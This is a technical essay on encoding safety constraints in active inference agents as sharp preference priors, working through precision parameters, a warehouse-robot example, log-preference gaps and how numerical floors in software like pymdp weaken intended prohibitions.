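# Precision of preference priors as a way to put safety constraints before task goals

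## What does it mean to give an agent its goals and safety rules as probabilities?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent chooses what to do by Bayesian inference, using a model of the world that also contains its goals. It came from neuroscience, where Karl Friston is its best-known proponent, and now has followers in psychiatry, robotics and machine learning. An active inference agent starts from a probability distribution over the outcomes it "expects" to observe, whereas most goal-directed machines are designed to maximize a number called a reward. The agent acts to make its observations match the distribution. A goal is an outcome with a high probability, and a safety rule can be expressed as an outcome with a very low one. When the task conflicts with the rule, which one the agent follows depends largely on how sharply the distribution separates the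 outcomes.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, uses the example of a cup of tea to explain this sense of "expects" in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. A person who predicts holding a cup in a few seconds, but whose hand is still empty, can either drop the prediction or pick up the cup and make it true. Some predictions must be closed to revision, or the agent would give up every goal at the first sign that it wasn't met. Kulveit's example is body temperature. Evolution has fixed that prediction, so someone who is getting cold can't just start expecting to be cold and has to act. The literature calls this a "fixed prior", a term Kulveit thinks is unfortunate. Without one, Kulveit says, the agent would explore a little and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable. Kulveit adds that neuroscientists dispute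 whether brains produce action this way. A designer can build a machine on this principle even if brains don't use it.

### The generative model

The agent's generative model is its probabilistic account of how the world produces what it observes. In the usual discrete version, time runs in steps. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states, which the agent cannot see directly; the state gives rise to observations, and actions change the state. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. The model has four parts, each with a customary letter:

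- A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. A smoke alarm that goes off in 99% of fires and on 2% of ordinary days is a very small A.
- B gives the probability of each next state, for every present state and action.
- C is the preference prior, the probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent wants.
- D gives the agent's beliefs about the state in which things start.

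Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, built such an agent for a small puzzle that shows all four at work. Three coloured balls lie in a row, the agent can look at only one of them at a time, and it has to name a colour. If the centre ball is green, the right answer is green. If it is red, the right answer is the colour of the ball on the left, and if it is blue, the colour of the ball on the right. A holds this rule, together with what the agent sees when it looks at each place. B holds the facts that the balls keep their colours during a trial and that looking left moves the gaze to the left. D makes the colours random at the outset. The preferences concern feedback, with log-probabilities of 0 for no feedback, 2 for "correct" and −6 for "incorrect". (Friston and colleagues write the preferences with a small c and use the capital for something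 else; the capital is the commoner usage.)

A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. This gives about 0.12 for no feedback, 0.88 for "correct" and 0.0003 for "incorrect". The original numbers are in nats, the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. A difference of one nat means a probability ratio of about 2.7, so the eight nats between "correct" and "incorrect" mean a ratio of about 3,000. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that log-preferences have meaning only up to an additive constant, so adding 10 to all three numbers would leave the agent unchanged. Doubling all three, however, would widen the gap to 16 nats, a ratio of nearly nine million. The multiplier, here 2, is the preference precision, which sets how sharply the preference prior separates one outcome from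 another.

A, B and D describe the world, and an agent can learn them from experience. C describes the agent's purpose, and the designer usually writes it in advance, but Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from the outcomes they found they could achieve. They note that such an agent may settle into a niche that looks perverse from outside, even one that minimises reward. A designer who wants a safety rule to last would have to put it in a part of C that learning cannot change.

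An agent's preferences are easy to confuse with its predictions, because both are probabilities of the same outcomes. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) criticize the literature for writing both with the same symbol, and they call the prediction the "forecast" and the preference the "target". A robot's forecast may give a collision a 5% chance on a particular route while its target gives a collision one chance in a million. The two numbers don't contradict each other, and the gap between them steers the robot away from that route.

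Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers have studied the design of C surprisingly little given its importance. They compared hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with soft goals, which spread it over several. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one without knowing beforehand what their moves would do. They ran ten agents of each kind over 200 episodes. Among agents that also had a preferred square for every step along the way, those with hard goals did better. All of them reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on, while those with soft goals still failed occasionally. Among agents given only the final corner as a goal, those with soft goals did marginally better. Sharpening a preference therefore did not always help, even on a simple task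 in a tiny world. The grid had no forbidden squares, so the experiment did not test sharp prohibitions.

### How the agent scores and picks a plan

A candidate sequence of actions is called a policy in this literature. The agent gives every policy a score, its expected free energy, and lower is better. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, present this as a postulate about how the agent decides, on a par with the assumption in decision theory that people maximise expected utility. They derive two equivalent forms of the score. For a policy π, outcomes o and hidden states s, one form is risk plus ambiguity:

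G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + E( H( P(o | s) ) )

The other is the negative expected log-preference minus the information gain:

G(π) = − E( ln C(o) ) − E( KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) )

Q is the agent's forecast under the policy, and E is an average over that forecast. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

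Risk measures how far the forecast outcomes lie from the preferred ones. It is zero when the two distributions match. It grows quickly when the forecast gives even a few per cent probability to an outcome to which C assigns almost none, which makes the scheme attractive for safety rules. Ambiguity measures how unreliable the observations would be in the states to which the policy leads. For example, driving into a dark corner full of reflections worsens a robot's score because its observations there would be unreliable.

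In the other form, the expected log-preference is the average of the log-preferences, weighted by how likely the policy makes each outcome. Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden states to change once it sees the outcome. In the three-ball puzzle, this term rewards a look at the centre ball, which brings no feedback but shows the agent where to look next. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a small grid world and ran their agents in it. The active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner kept exploring to improve their models, but an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that learns only from reward, did not.

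The two forms agree because they differ only in where they put the entropy of the forecast outcomes. Risk is the negative expected log-preference minus that entropy. Part of the entropy, the ambiguity, comes from noisy observations. The rest, the information gain, comes from uncertainty about the hidden state, which an observation can remove. Every term in the sum is in nats, so preferences and information gain trade off at a fixed rate. A safety rule written into C enters the same sum, so it must outweigh the other terms to hold.

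The agreement holds only if C ranges over observations ("the bumper registers a contact"). A designer could also state preferences over hidden states ("the robot is touching a person"), as Torresan and colleagues do. Champion and colleagues examined four formulas in use, one of them with risk over states, and found that a single definition yields all four only for the limited class of preferences compatible with A. A sharp safety preference can easily fall outside that class. If a contact sensor goes off at least 1% of the time in every state, no mixture of states makes it go off less often, so a preferred alarm probability of one in a million is unattainable under the agent's own model. The agent can still compute its score with such a preference, but the observation-based and state-based formulas may then rank the policies differently.

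The agent then chooses a policy by a softmax over negative expected free energy, so the probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−γG(π)). The policy precision, γ, sets how consistently the agent picks the policy it scores best. With γ at 1, a policy that scores five nats worse than another is about 150 times less likely; with γ near zero, the agent picks almost at random. Sweeney and colleagues add a term for habit, which makes the agent's usual policies more likely. Torresan and colleagues add a term for the evidence, from observations so far, about which policy the agent has been following. Policy precision differs from preference precision, and *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes several other uses of the word "precision" in theories of action.

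### How this differs from a reward function

A log-preference can serve as a reward. Sweeney and colleagues get an ordinary utility function by taking the logarithm of the preference distribution, and Sajid and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two is in one sense a false one. But in reinforcement learning the reward is a special signal, whereas an active inference agent can have preferences over any observation, and how rewarding an outcome is depends on the agent, not the environment. The aims also differ. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution seeks outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. By that standard, three wrong answers in ten thousand are acceptable for the agent in the three-ball puzzle. This difference shrinks as the preferences become more precise. *Reward Maximisation through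 Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that if C puts all its weight on the trajectories that maximise reward, the action sequences that active inference selects maximise reward too. It also proves that the standard scheme can find the best action for every state the agent might be in only when planning one step ahead. Doing so for longer plans requires a recursive version called sophisticated inference.

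### Making the safety rule come first

The proposal is to write the safety rule into C beside the task, and to make that part of C so sharp that the agent follows the rule whenever the two conflict. For a yes-or-no outcome such as touching a person, sharpness is measured by the log-preference gap, which is the difference in nats between the log-preferences for the permitted and forbidden outcomes. The hope is that a large enough gap gives the rule priority without a separate enforcement mechanism. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, suggests placing safety constraints among the preferences of agents built on language models.

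The idea that precision decides which goal comes first is older and comes from brain science. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) described behaviour as a hierarchy from reflexes up to long-range plans, and argued that the level with the highest precision guides what the animal does. They used this to explain the well-known finding that rats trained for a very long time to press a lever for food keep pressing after the food has lost its appeal. In their account, training has made the lower level so precise that the higher level, which has access to the change in motivation, can no longer correct it.

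Three years later, in *Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018), the same three researchers applied the idea to preferences themselves. In their model, one system works out how to reach goals, and another, the motivational system, sets how precise each preference should be. Their example is a diner on a diet who sees a cake. If the motivational system infers that the diet matters more, the preference for the taste of cake loses precision, and the preference for evidence of abstinence ("I've chosen the healthy option") gains it. They compare this to attention, in that the agent attends to a precise preference when it weighs up its plans.

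This is a theory of the brain, with little direct evidence for the part that matters here. In 2018, Pezzulo and colleagues simulated a game about whether to accept a low offer or wait for a better one. The simulation has no explicit hierarchy, and the precision that changes in it belongs to policies, not preferences. The theory also deliberately makes priority depend on context. In the restaurant example, the thought that today is the diner's birthday may override the diet. That is sensible for a diet, but a safety rule that could be overridden this way would be of little use. Anyone who borrows the mechanism for safety therefore has to hold fixed the priorities that Pezzulo and colleagues designed to vary, and the rats illustrate what may happen when a precision is too high and cannot adjust.

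### A warehouse robot

A small example shows the arithmetic. A warehouse robot has a parcel to deliver, and people walk about on the floor. The robot has three policies. The fast route delivers the parcel on time but has a 5% chance of touching a person. The slow route delivers it late and has a 0.1% chance of touching a person. If the robot waits where it is, it delivers nothing and touches nobody. The percentages are forecasts from the robot's own model, which may be wrong about the warehouse.

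| Policy | Delivery | Task log-preference (nats) | Forecast chance of touching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | On time | 0 | 5% |
| Slow route | Late | −1 | 0.1% |
| Wait | None | −3 | 0% |

The zero for on-time delivery is only a reference point, since log-preferences have no absolute level. The differences between the values make on-time delivery about 2.7 times as probable as late delivery under the preference prior, and about 20 times as probable as no delivery. Contact with a person is a separate kind of observation with its own entry in C. The two entries are added, as in the agent of Friston and colleagues, whose expected free energy is a sum over kinds of observation. If the robot had no preference about contact, it would favour the fast route. The log-preference gap between "no contact" and "contact" still has to be specified.

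## Which precision decides how much a safety rule counts?

The warehouse robot still needs a value for the log-preference gap between "no contact" and "contact". That gap depends on a precision, a word the literature uses for several quantities. Allen, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *In the Body's Eye*, a simulation of how the heartbeat affects perception, describe precision as a feature of a probability distribution. One can measure it by the distribution's negative entropy, inverse temperature or inverse variance, but one must first specify the distribution. An active inference agent has several, so a designer who simply "raises the precision" might change what the robot believes, how consistently it acts, or how strongly it prefers to avoid touching someone.

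### Four kinds of precision

Likelihood precision belongs to A, the part of the model that links hidden states to observations. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, raise the probabilities in A to a power, ζ, and rescale them to add up to one. With ζ at 0.5, the smoke alarm's 99% chance of going off in a fire becomes 91% in the agent's model, and its 2% chance on an ordinary day becomes 12.5%. With ζ at zero, the alarm gives the agent no information about whether there is a fire. *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* points out that observations become deterministic as ζ grows without limit. The meaning of likelihood precision varies between papers. In Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, which compares likelihood precision with changes of preference in a foraging agent, the "precision" is the probability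 of a correct reading.

Transition precision, ω, does the same for B. If the robot's model gives a person in the aisle a 90% chance of still being there at the next step and a 10% chance of having left, an ω of 0.5 lowers the 90% to 75%.

Both precisions can change the behaviour of an agent that has no preferences. Parr and Friston simulated such an agent, which moved its gaze among four stimuli whose identities could change. It looked less often where it believed its vision was unreliable, and it returned sooner to a stimulus it believed was changeable. In each case, the precision changed how much the agent expected to learn from looking.

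Policy precision, γ, multiplies each plan's whole score in the softmax that turns scores into choice probabilities. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* compares it to the inverse temperature of an ordinary softmax rule, except that the agent re-infers γ from moment to moment. When γ is low, an agent can rank a safe plan first and still choose a dangerous one. If γ is 0.2 and the safe plan scores five nats higher than the dangerous one, the agent takes the dangerous plan 27% of the time.

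Preference precision, β, is the exponent on C, or equivalently the multiplier on the log-preferences. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, give the two possibilities log-preferences of λ and −λ, a gap of 2λ. If the preference is a Gaussian curve, over the robot's speed for example, the inverse variance acts as the multiplier, so halving the curve's width quadruples the precision.

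| Precision | Where it enters | What happens when it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, ζ | Exponent on A | Observations count as better evidence about hidden states |
| Transition, ω | Exponent on B | The agent expects the world to change more predictably |
| Policy, γ | Multiplier on G in the softmax | The agent picks its best-scoring policy more consistently |
| Preference, β | Exponent on C | Differences between outcomes weigh more in G |

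Much of this literature leaves out the last row, the precision of preferences. For discrete models, Limanowski and colleagues name uncertainty about observations, transitions and policies, and mention preferences only to remark that serotonin may be related to them. Allen and colleagues count four kinds of precision in their model, two for the senses and two for transitions. *How light reshapes the mind*, a model of the effects of indoor lighting, distinguishes three precisions, which it lists as policy precision, likelihood precision and the parameters of A, B and D. Leaving out preference precision makes sense in work on perception and movement, but it is the quantity that matters most for a safety rule.

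Limanowski and colleagues describe a simulated arm that shows how the precisions differ. The arm had to point at whichever of three targets was highlighted, and the researchers disturbed one precision at a time. When they lowered policy precision, the arm hovered near the middle without settling on a target. When they raised sensory precision, it pointed more or less normally but had exaggerated reflexes. None of the disturbances they describe involved the arm's preferences.

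### Sharper preferences and more consistent choices

Raising β and raising γ both make an agent pursue its preferences more firmly, so it is easy to take them for the same thing. A little algebra separates them. Write U(π) for the expected log-preference of a policy when β is 1, and I(π) for its information gain. The score is then

G(π) = − U(π) − I(π)

Raising C to the power β changes each log-preference from ln C(o) to β ln C(o) − ln Z, where Z is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Z is the same for every policy of a given length, so it cannot affect the choice between them. What remains is

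G(π) = − βU(π) − I(π) + constant

The softmax multiplies this score by −γ and exponentiates it. For two policies, the logarithm of the odds that the agent takes the first is therefore

ln( P(π₁) / P(π₂) ) = γ( βΔU + ΔI )

where ΔU and ΔI are the leads of π₁ over π₂ in expected log-preference and information gain. Policy precision multiplies both leads. Since γ is positive, it cannot change the sign of the sum, and so it cannot change which policy the agent ranks first. Preference precision multiplies only ΔU and can reverse the ranking. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, give the limiting case for γ, under another letter: as it goes to infinity, the agent simply takes the action with the lowest expected free energy.

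Doubling β also does not double the risk term, because risk includes the entropy of the forecast outcomes, which β does not affect.

Suppose the robot has to choose between two empty aisles. The familiar one suits its preferences better by 0.5 nats, while the unmapped one offers 0.8 nats more information.

| β | γ | Lead of the unmapped aisle, after multiplying by γ | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
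| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1 | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.42 | 40% |

Raising γ tenfold makes the robot explore almost every time, while raising β tenfold makes it almost never explore. The weight of preferences in the choice is the product of β and γ, so the two changes in the last row cancel for preferences, but information has only a tenth of its original weight. If both aisles offered the same information, only the product would affect the choice, and nobody could work out β and γ separately by watching the robot.

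Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, draw the same distinction in words. In their account, the precision of preferences and the agent's uncertainty set the balance between reward and information, while policy precision sets how random the behaviour is. (Their β is something else, the inverse of the expected policy precision, so a high β in their paper means a more erratic agent.)

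In one simulation by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, higher policy precision made an agent more curious. Blanchard and colleagues had found that monkeys gambling for water preferred the gamble that came with advance information about the result, and that this preference was stronger when more water was at stake. Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave their agent two options with equal rewards, one more informative than the other. When they held policy precision constant, the agent's preference for the informative option did not change with the size of the rewards. When they let expected policy precision rise from 0.5 for no food pellets to 2 for ten, the preference grew with the rewards, as it had in the monkeys. Sharper preferences could not have produced this result, because the two options had equal rewards and ΔU was therefore zero.

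In another simulation, a rat in a maze could take a small, certain reward or try an arm that held a larger reward 75% of the time, a probability the rat did not know. When the researchers removed the term in the score that rewards learning about such probabilities, a rat with high policy precision never discovered that the uncertain arm was better. A rat with low precision eventually found out by trying the arm by chance. Low policy precision thus also produces exploration, but this exploration is random and ignores what the agent has yet to learn.

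Marković and colleagues tested preference precision by itself. Their agents chose repeatedly among 10 to 80 options, of which all but one paid out half the time and the best paid out slightly more often. The agents always took the option with the lowest expected free energy, so policy precision played no part. In the simplified version of their rule, the agent picks the option with the highest value of

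2λμ + 1/(2ν)

where μ is the payout rate it expects and ν counts its observations of that option, starting from two imaginary ones. The precision λ appears only in the first term. With λ at 0.1, an option that the agent has never tried scores 0.35 and beats a well-tested one that pays out 70% of the time, which scores about 0.15. With λ at 5, the well-tested option wins by 7.0 to 5.25.

Agents with very weak preferences kept exploring at the expense of reward, and those with very strong ones committed too early and could miss the best option. Marković and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.1 gave close to the best performance in a range of conditions. That is a log-preference gap of only 0.2 nats, which makes a payout about 1.2 times as probable as no payout under the preference prior. A gap that small would be useless for a safety rule. If one precision governed all of an agent's preferences,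 a designer who made it high enough for safety would also make the agent a poor learner.

### A separate precision for safety

A single precision has a more serious defect, which appears in the warehouse robot example even without information gain. Suppose the designer sets the gap between "no contact" and "contact" at 10 nats. The slow route lowers the chance of contact from 5% to 0.1%, which is worth 0.049 × 10, or 0.49 nats. The fast route delivers on time, which is worth 1 nat. The fast route is therefore worth 0.51 nats more, and with γ at 1 the robot prefers it by odds of about 1.7 to 1.

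To fix this, the designer multiplies all the log-preferences by 10. Safety is now worth 4.9 nats and punctuality 10, so the fast route leads by 5.1 nats and the odds in its favour rise to about 160 to 1. Sharpening every preference equally keeps the ratio between safety and task the same, so the robot still favours the dangerous route and now chooses it more reliably.

The remedy is to give each kind of outcome its own precision:

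G(π) = − β_task U_task(π) − β_safety U_safety(π) − I(π)

If the designer multiplies only the log-preferences about contact by 10, safety is worth 4.9 nats and punctuality is still worth 1. The slow route now leads by 3.9 nats, or odds of about 50 to 1. The diner in the account by Pezzulo and colleagues already had preferences weighted separately in this way.

A safety rule's priority depends on the ratio of the safety precision to the task precision, not on the safety precision alone. Suppose an urgent parcel arrives and someone raises the value of punctuality from 1 nat to 10. The fast route then scores higher again, by 5.1 nats, although nobody has changed the safety rule. Anyone who can change the task preferences can therefore also change the rule's priority.

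### Two shapes of sharp preference

Even a separate safety precision needs a difference to multiply, and some preferences that researchers would call sharp contain no difference between a forbidden outcome and an ordinary failure. Suppose every run of the robot ends in one of four outcomes, all covered by a single distribution. One designer puts nearly all the probability on the goal. Another excludes contact and spreads the probability evenly over the other three outcomes.

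| Outcome | Concentrated on the goal: probability | Log-preference | Flat with one exclusion: probability | Log-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time | 0.997 | −0.003 | about 1/3 | −1.1 |
| Delivered late | 0.001 | −6.9 | about 1/3 | −1.1 |
| Not delivered | 0.001 | −6.9 | about 1/3 | −1.1 |
| Person touched | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |

The concentrated preference gives touching a person a very low probability, but it gives late delivery the same one, so the gap between the two is zero. Raising β doesn't help, because β only multiplies that gap. The hard goals that Torresan and colleagues gave their agents have this shape. The flat preference puts 12.7 nats between contact and each of the other outcomes. This prohibits contact but gives the robot no reason to deliver anything. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use the flat shape for an agent that must not run out of energy,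 with a low probability for zero energy and equal ones for everything else.

Suppose the robot must now choose between a risky plan, with a 95% chance of on-time delivery and a 5% chance of touching a person, and a cautious plan that is certain to deliver late. If we ignore information gain, the expected log-preferences under the concentrated preference are −0.35 for the risky plan and −6.9 for the cautious one, so the robot chooses the risky plan by a margin of more than six nats. Under the flat preference they are −1.73 and −1.10, so it chooses the cautious plan.

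Negative entropy, one of the measures that Allen and colleagues mention, would mislead a designer comparing these two preferences. The concentrated preference has an entropy of 0.02 nats and the flat one has an entropy of 1.1, against a maximum of 1.39 for four outcomes. By this measure the concentrated preference is much more precise, even though it treats touching a person as no worse than being late. Making contact a billion times less probable under the flat preference would barely change its entropy. It would change the log-preference gap between the forbidden outcome and the permitted alternatives, so that gap is the quantity to check.

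A designer can also rank the permitted outcomes while prohibiting others. For example, the log-preferences could be 0 for on-time delivery, −1 for late delivery, −3 for no delivery and −30 for contact. A softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035 for the permitted outcomes and less than one in a trillion for contact. The robot now has a reason to deliver on time, but it still chooses the cautious plan over the risky one, by a margin of half a nat.

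## How does a near-zero preferred probability act as a hard constraint?

A hard constraint is a rule that no gain on the task can outweigh. A preference prior can express such a rule exactly by giving the forbidden outcome a probability of zero. Any nonzero probability sets only a finite penalty, so the agent will break the rule if the gain on the task is large enough. Both results follow from the logarithm of the preferred probability in the risk term. This is awkward for designers because a penalty large enough to deter small risks can require a probability too small for a computer to store.

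### Zero and almost zero

For discrete outcomes, risk is a sum with one term for each outcome:

KL( Q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) = Σ Q(o | π) ln( Q(o | π) / C(o) )

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts contact with a person with probability p, and its preference prior assigns contact a probability c. Contact then adds p ln(p/c) to the risk. If p stays at 5% while c shrinks towards zero, this term grows without limit. At c = 0 it is infinite for any p above zero, even one in a trillion. If p is exactly zero, the term is zero by convention, so a policy that cannot lead to contact gets no penalty from this term.

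If a policy's risk is infinite and the other terms are finite, its expected free energy is infinite. The softmax then gives the policy a probability of exactly zero at any positive policy precision. The robot will not take a route where contact has a nonzero probability under its model, however urgent the parcel, as long as it has an alternative with no chance of contact.

The order of the two distributions matters. With C first and Q second, an outcome with zero preferred probability would add nothing to the sum, and the infinite penalty would instead apply to policies that ruled out an outcome with nonzero preferred probability.

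Zeros in A, the part of the model that links states to observations, have a similar effect on beliefs. In the grid world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, an agent standing at a food source can see for certain whether there is food. The agent updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy, which would be infinite if it left any probability on the state that its observation contradicts. It therefore has to give that state zero probability.

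Exact zeros in C also erase distinctions a designer might want to keep. A route that is certain to end in contact and a route with a one-in-a-trillion chance of contact both have infinite risk, so an agent has no basis for choosing when every option carries some chance of contact.

The same problem arises when a designer uses zeros to express a goal. In their hard goals, Torresan and colleagues gave the non-goal squares probabilities close to zero, but not exactly zero. If those probabilities had been exactly zero, every policy available to the agents whose only goal was the final corner would have had infinite risk from the first move, because none could reach the corner immediately.

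### The price of a violation

Once c is above zero, the price is easy to work out. Let L be the log-preference gap, ln C(no contact) − ln C(contact). For a policy with a probability p of contact, the expected log-preference about contact is

(1 − p) ln C(no contact) + p ln C(contact) = ln C(no contact) − pL

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so what distinguishes one policy from another is the charge pL. Now compare a risky policy with a safer one. If the risky policy has an extra probability q of contact and does better on the task by g nats, then, leaving information gain aside, it wins whenever

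qL < g

The agent chooses the safer policy when L is larger than g/q. In the warehouse, q is 0.049 (5% minus 0.1%) and g is 1 nat, so the robot should switch to the slow route when L passes 1/0.049, or about 20.4 nats.

| Preferred probability of contact | Gap (nats) | Charge for the fast route's extra risk (nats) | Better-scoring route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.68 | Fast, by 0.32 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 20.4 | 1.00 | Tie |
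| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 1.35 | Slow, by 0.35 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 1.81 | Slow, by 0.81 |

The robot still prefers the fast route when a designer gives contact a preferred probability of one in a million, because the penalty for contact is the negative logarithm of that probability. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ makes contact ten billion times less probable under the preference prior, but it makes the penalty only 2.7 times as large.

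The rule also gives the largest extra risk the agent will accept for a given gain, which is g/L. For a gain of one nat, a robot with a gap of 13.8 nats accepts up to 7.2% extra risk of contact, and one with a gap of 36.8 nats accepts up to 2.7%. These figures are probably more useful to a designer than the preferred probability, because the designer can compare them directly with the risks that people tolerate in a warehouse.

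How reliably the robot takes the better-scoring route still depends on policy precision. At a gap of 36.8 nats and a policy precision of 1, the robot takes the fast route 28% of the time. pymdp, a Python library for active inference, sets policy precision to 16 by default, which raises the odds of the slow route over the fast one to about 390,000 to 1.

Information gain raises the threshold slightly. Contact with a person is harder to predict on the fast route than on the slow one, so observing the outcome gives the robot more information. If its bumper sensor is perfectly reliable, this difference adds 0.19 nats to the fast route's lead and raises the threshold from 20.4 to 24.3 nats.

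### Violations that last

So far, the robot is penalized for contact only once. A forbidden outcome that persists is penalized at every step, so a modest gap can add up to a very large penalty.

The agent in the study by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote "dies" when its energy reaches zero, and it stays dead. The preferred probability of zero energy is one in a million, so each step spent dead costs 13.8 nats. The agent discounts every further step into the future by a factor of 0.99, and the total comes to

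13.8 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1,382 nats

With that penalty, the extra 4.9% risk on the robot's fast route would count for about 68 nats against it, which far outweighs the benefit of arriving on time. The penalty multiplies only if the agent's model predicts that the violation will last. A brief collision that badly hurts someone would be penalized for only one step unless the model also included the injury and a preference against it.

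Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tried other prices for death. When death cost nothing, agents with low or moderate policy precision came to rank a nearly dead state above a well-fed one. At 1,382 nats, the price consistent with the stated preference, the agent avoided risk strongly and lived far longer, but it kept to a much smaller part of the grid. They settled on 100 nats for their main experiments, because the agent then both survived and explored. A price of 100 nats corresponds to a preferred probability of 0.37 for being dead, far from the one in a million that the risk term used. Someone who read only the preference prior would have overestimated the price of death about fourteenfold. (The price made little difference to agents with very high policy precision, which behaved almost identically at all three values.)

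### Prices too high to store as probabilities

Suppose the fast route were much safer, with a chance of contact only 0.1 percentage points above the slow route's. The robot would need a gap of 1/0.001, or 1,000 nats, to refuse even this risk for a gain of one nat. The preferred probability of contact would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

Double-precision numbers do not go that low. The smallest positive one in Python is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, according to *Floating Point Precision with Log Likelihoods* (2019), a tutorial on numerical errors. The logarithm of that number is −744, so a probability stored this way cannot express a finite gap wider than about 744 nats. Single-precision numbers, which are common in machine learning, limit the gap to about 103 nats. At that gap, a gain of one nat still justifies an extra risk of about 1%.

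Numbers too small for a computer to store become zero. The tutorial's example multiplies a hundred numbers, each equal to 10⁻⁵. The true answer is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, but Python returns 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Adding the hundred logarithms instead gives −1,151, which a computer can store easily. Statisticians often work this way, and *Arithmetic precision*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, describes the log scale as a remedy for numbers that are too small or too large.

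A designer who wants a gap of 1,000 nats should therefore enter log-probabilities instead of probabilities, with 0 for "no contact" and −1,000 for "contact". The software must also keep to logarithms afterwards. The documentation of an older version of pymdp describes C as a list of relative log-probabilities, which the program passes through a softmax before computing expected utility. The softmax exponentiates −1,000 and gets zero, so the designer's value is lost.

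ES 667 Interactives, a set of teaching pages with worked numerical examples, warns against taking a softmax and then a logarithm. The standard safe method subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials from each original entry, so the program never takes the logarithm of a tiny probability. For entries of 0 and −1,000, the sum is 1 to within rounding, its logarithm is 0, and the entries come out unchanged.

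### What software does with a zero

Setting a preferred probability to exactly zero, to prohibit an outcome absolutely, can cause an arithmetic error. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and zero times infinity is undefined, so the computer returns an error value called "not a number". The robot would encounter this error when evaluating waiting, the only policy with no chance of contact. By mathematical convention, the contact term for that policy is zero, but a program that multiplies the zero chance of contact by the logarithm directly would produce no valid score for the safest policy.

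Programmers commonly avoid the problem by adding a small constant to the probability before taking its logarithm, or by setting a minimum for the result. If the constant is 10⁻¹⁶, the logarithm of zero becomes −36.8, and the intended prohibition becomes a finite penalty of 36.8 nats. The robot then behaves as in the last row of the table. It takes the slow route when punctuality is worth one nat, but returns to the fast route if an urgent parcel makes punctuality worth more than 1.8 nats. If the fast route added 0.1% to the risk of contact, a gain of 0.04 nats would be enough. The designer couldn't see this from the list of preferences, because the entry for contact is still zero.

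The two main toolkits are pymdp and SPM, an older package written in MATLAB. pymdp's developers state that they translated most of its low-level mathematical functions from SPM and checked most of them against the originals, so pymdp could easily have inherited SPM's convention for zeros. In both the older and newer versions of pymdp, the descriptions of the expected utility functions leave out what happens to a zero. Simulations built on SPM may also differ in how they treat zeros, because researchers with a new application have to adapt parts of SPM's main script by hand, as Heins and colleagues (2022) point out in *pymdp*.

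A designer can measure the effective penalty for a violation by experiment. For example, the designer can switch off information gain, as pymdp allows, and offer a simulated agent a safe option and an option with a 10% chance of the forbidden outcome. The designer then raises the task value of the risky option step by step. If the agent switches to the risky option when its task value exceeds the safe option's by 3.7 nats, the penalty is about 37 nats, even if the preference prior appears to imply a different value.

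Confusing probabilities with log-probabilities can weaken the constraint more than a numerical floor does. Suppose a designer using the older version of pymdp enters 1 for "no contact" and 0 for "contact", intending that contact should never happen. The program treats these as log-probabilities, and the softmax turns them into 73% and 27%. The gap is only one nat, so the robot's fast route gets a penalty of less than 0.05 nats for its extra risk.

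### Ruling out states by working backwards

An agent can also exclude states by logic before it weighs up its preferences. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, developed such a method, called inductive planning, to help agents reach distant goals. The designer marks one or more hidden states as intended, and the agent works backwards from them:

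1. It lists the possible transitions between states, counting any whose probability exceeds a small threshold.
2. It finds the states from which it could reach an intended state in one step, then in two, and so on, until the set includes its present state. The number of steps is the length of the shortest path.
3. It marks as ineligible every state from which it could not finish the journey in the steps that would remain after its next move.
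4. It adds a penalty, H, to the score of each policy in proportion to the probability that the policy leads to an ineligible state.

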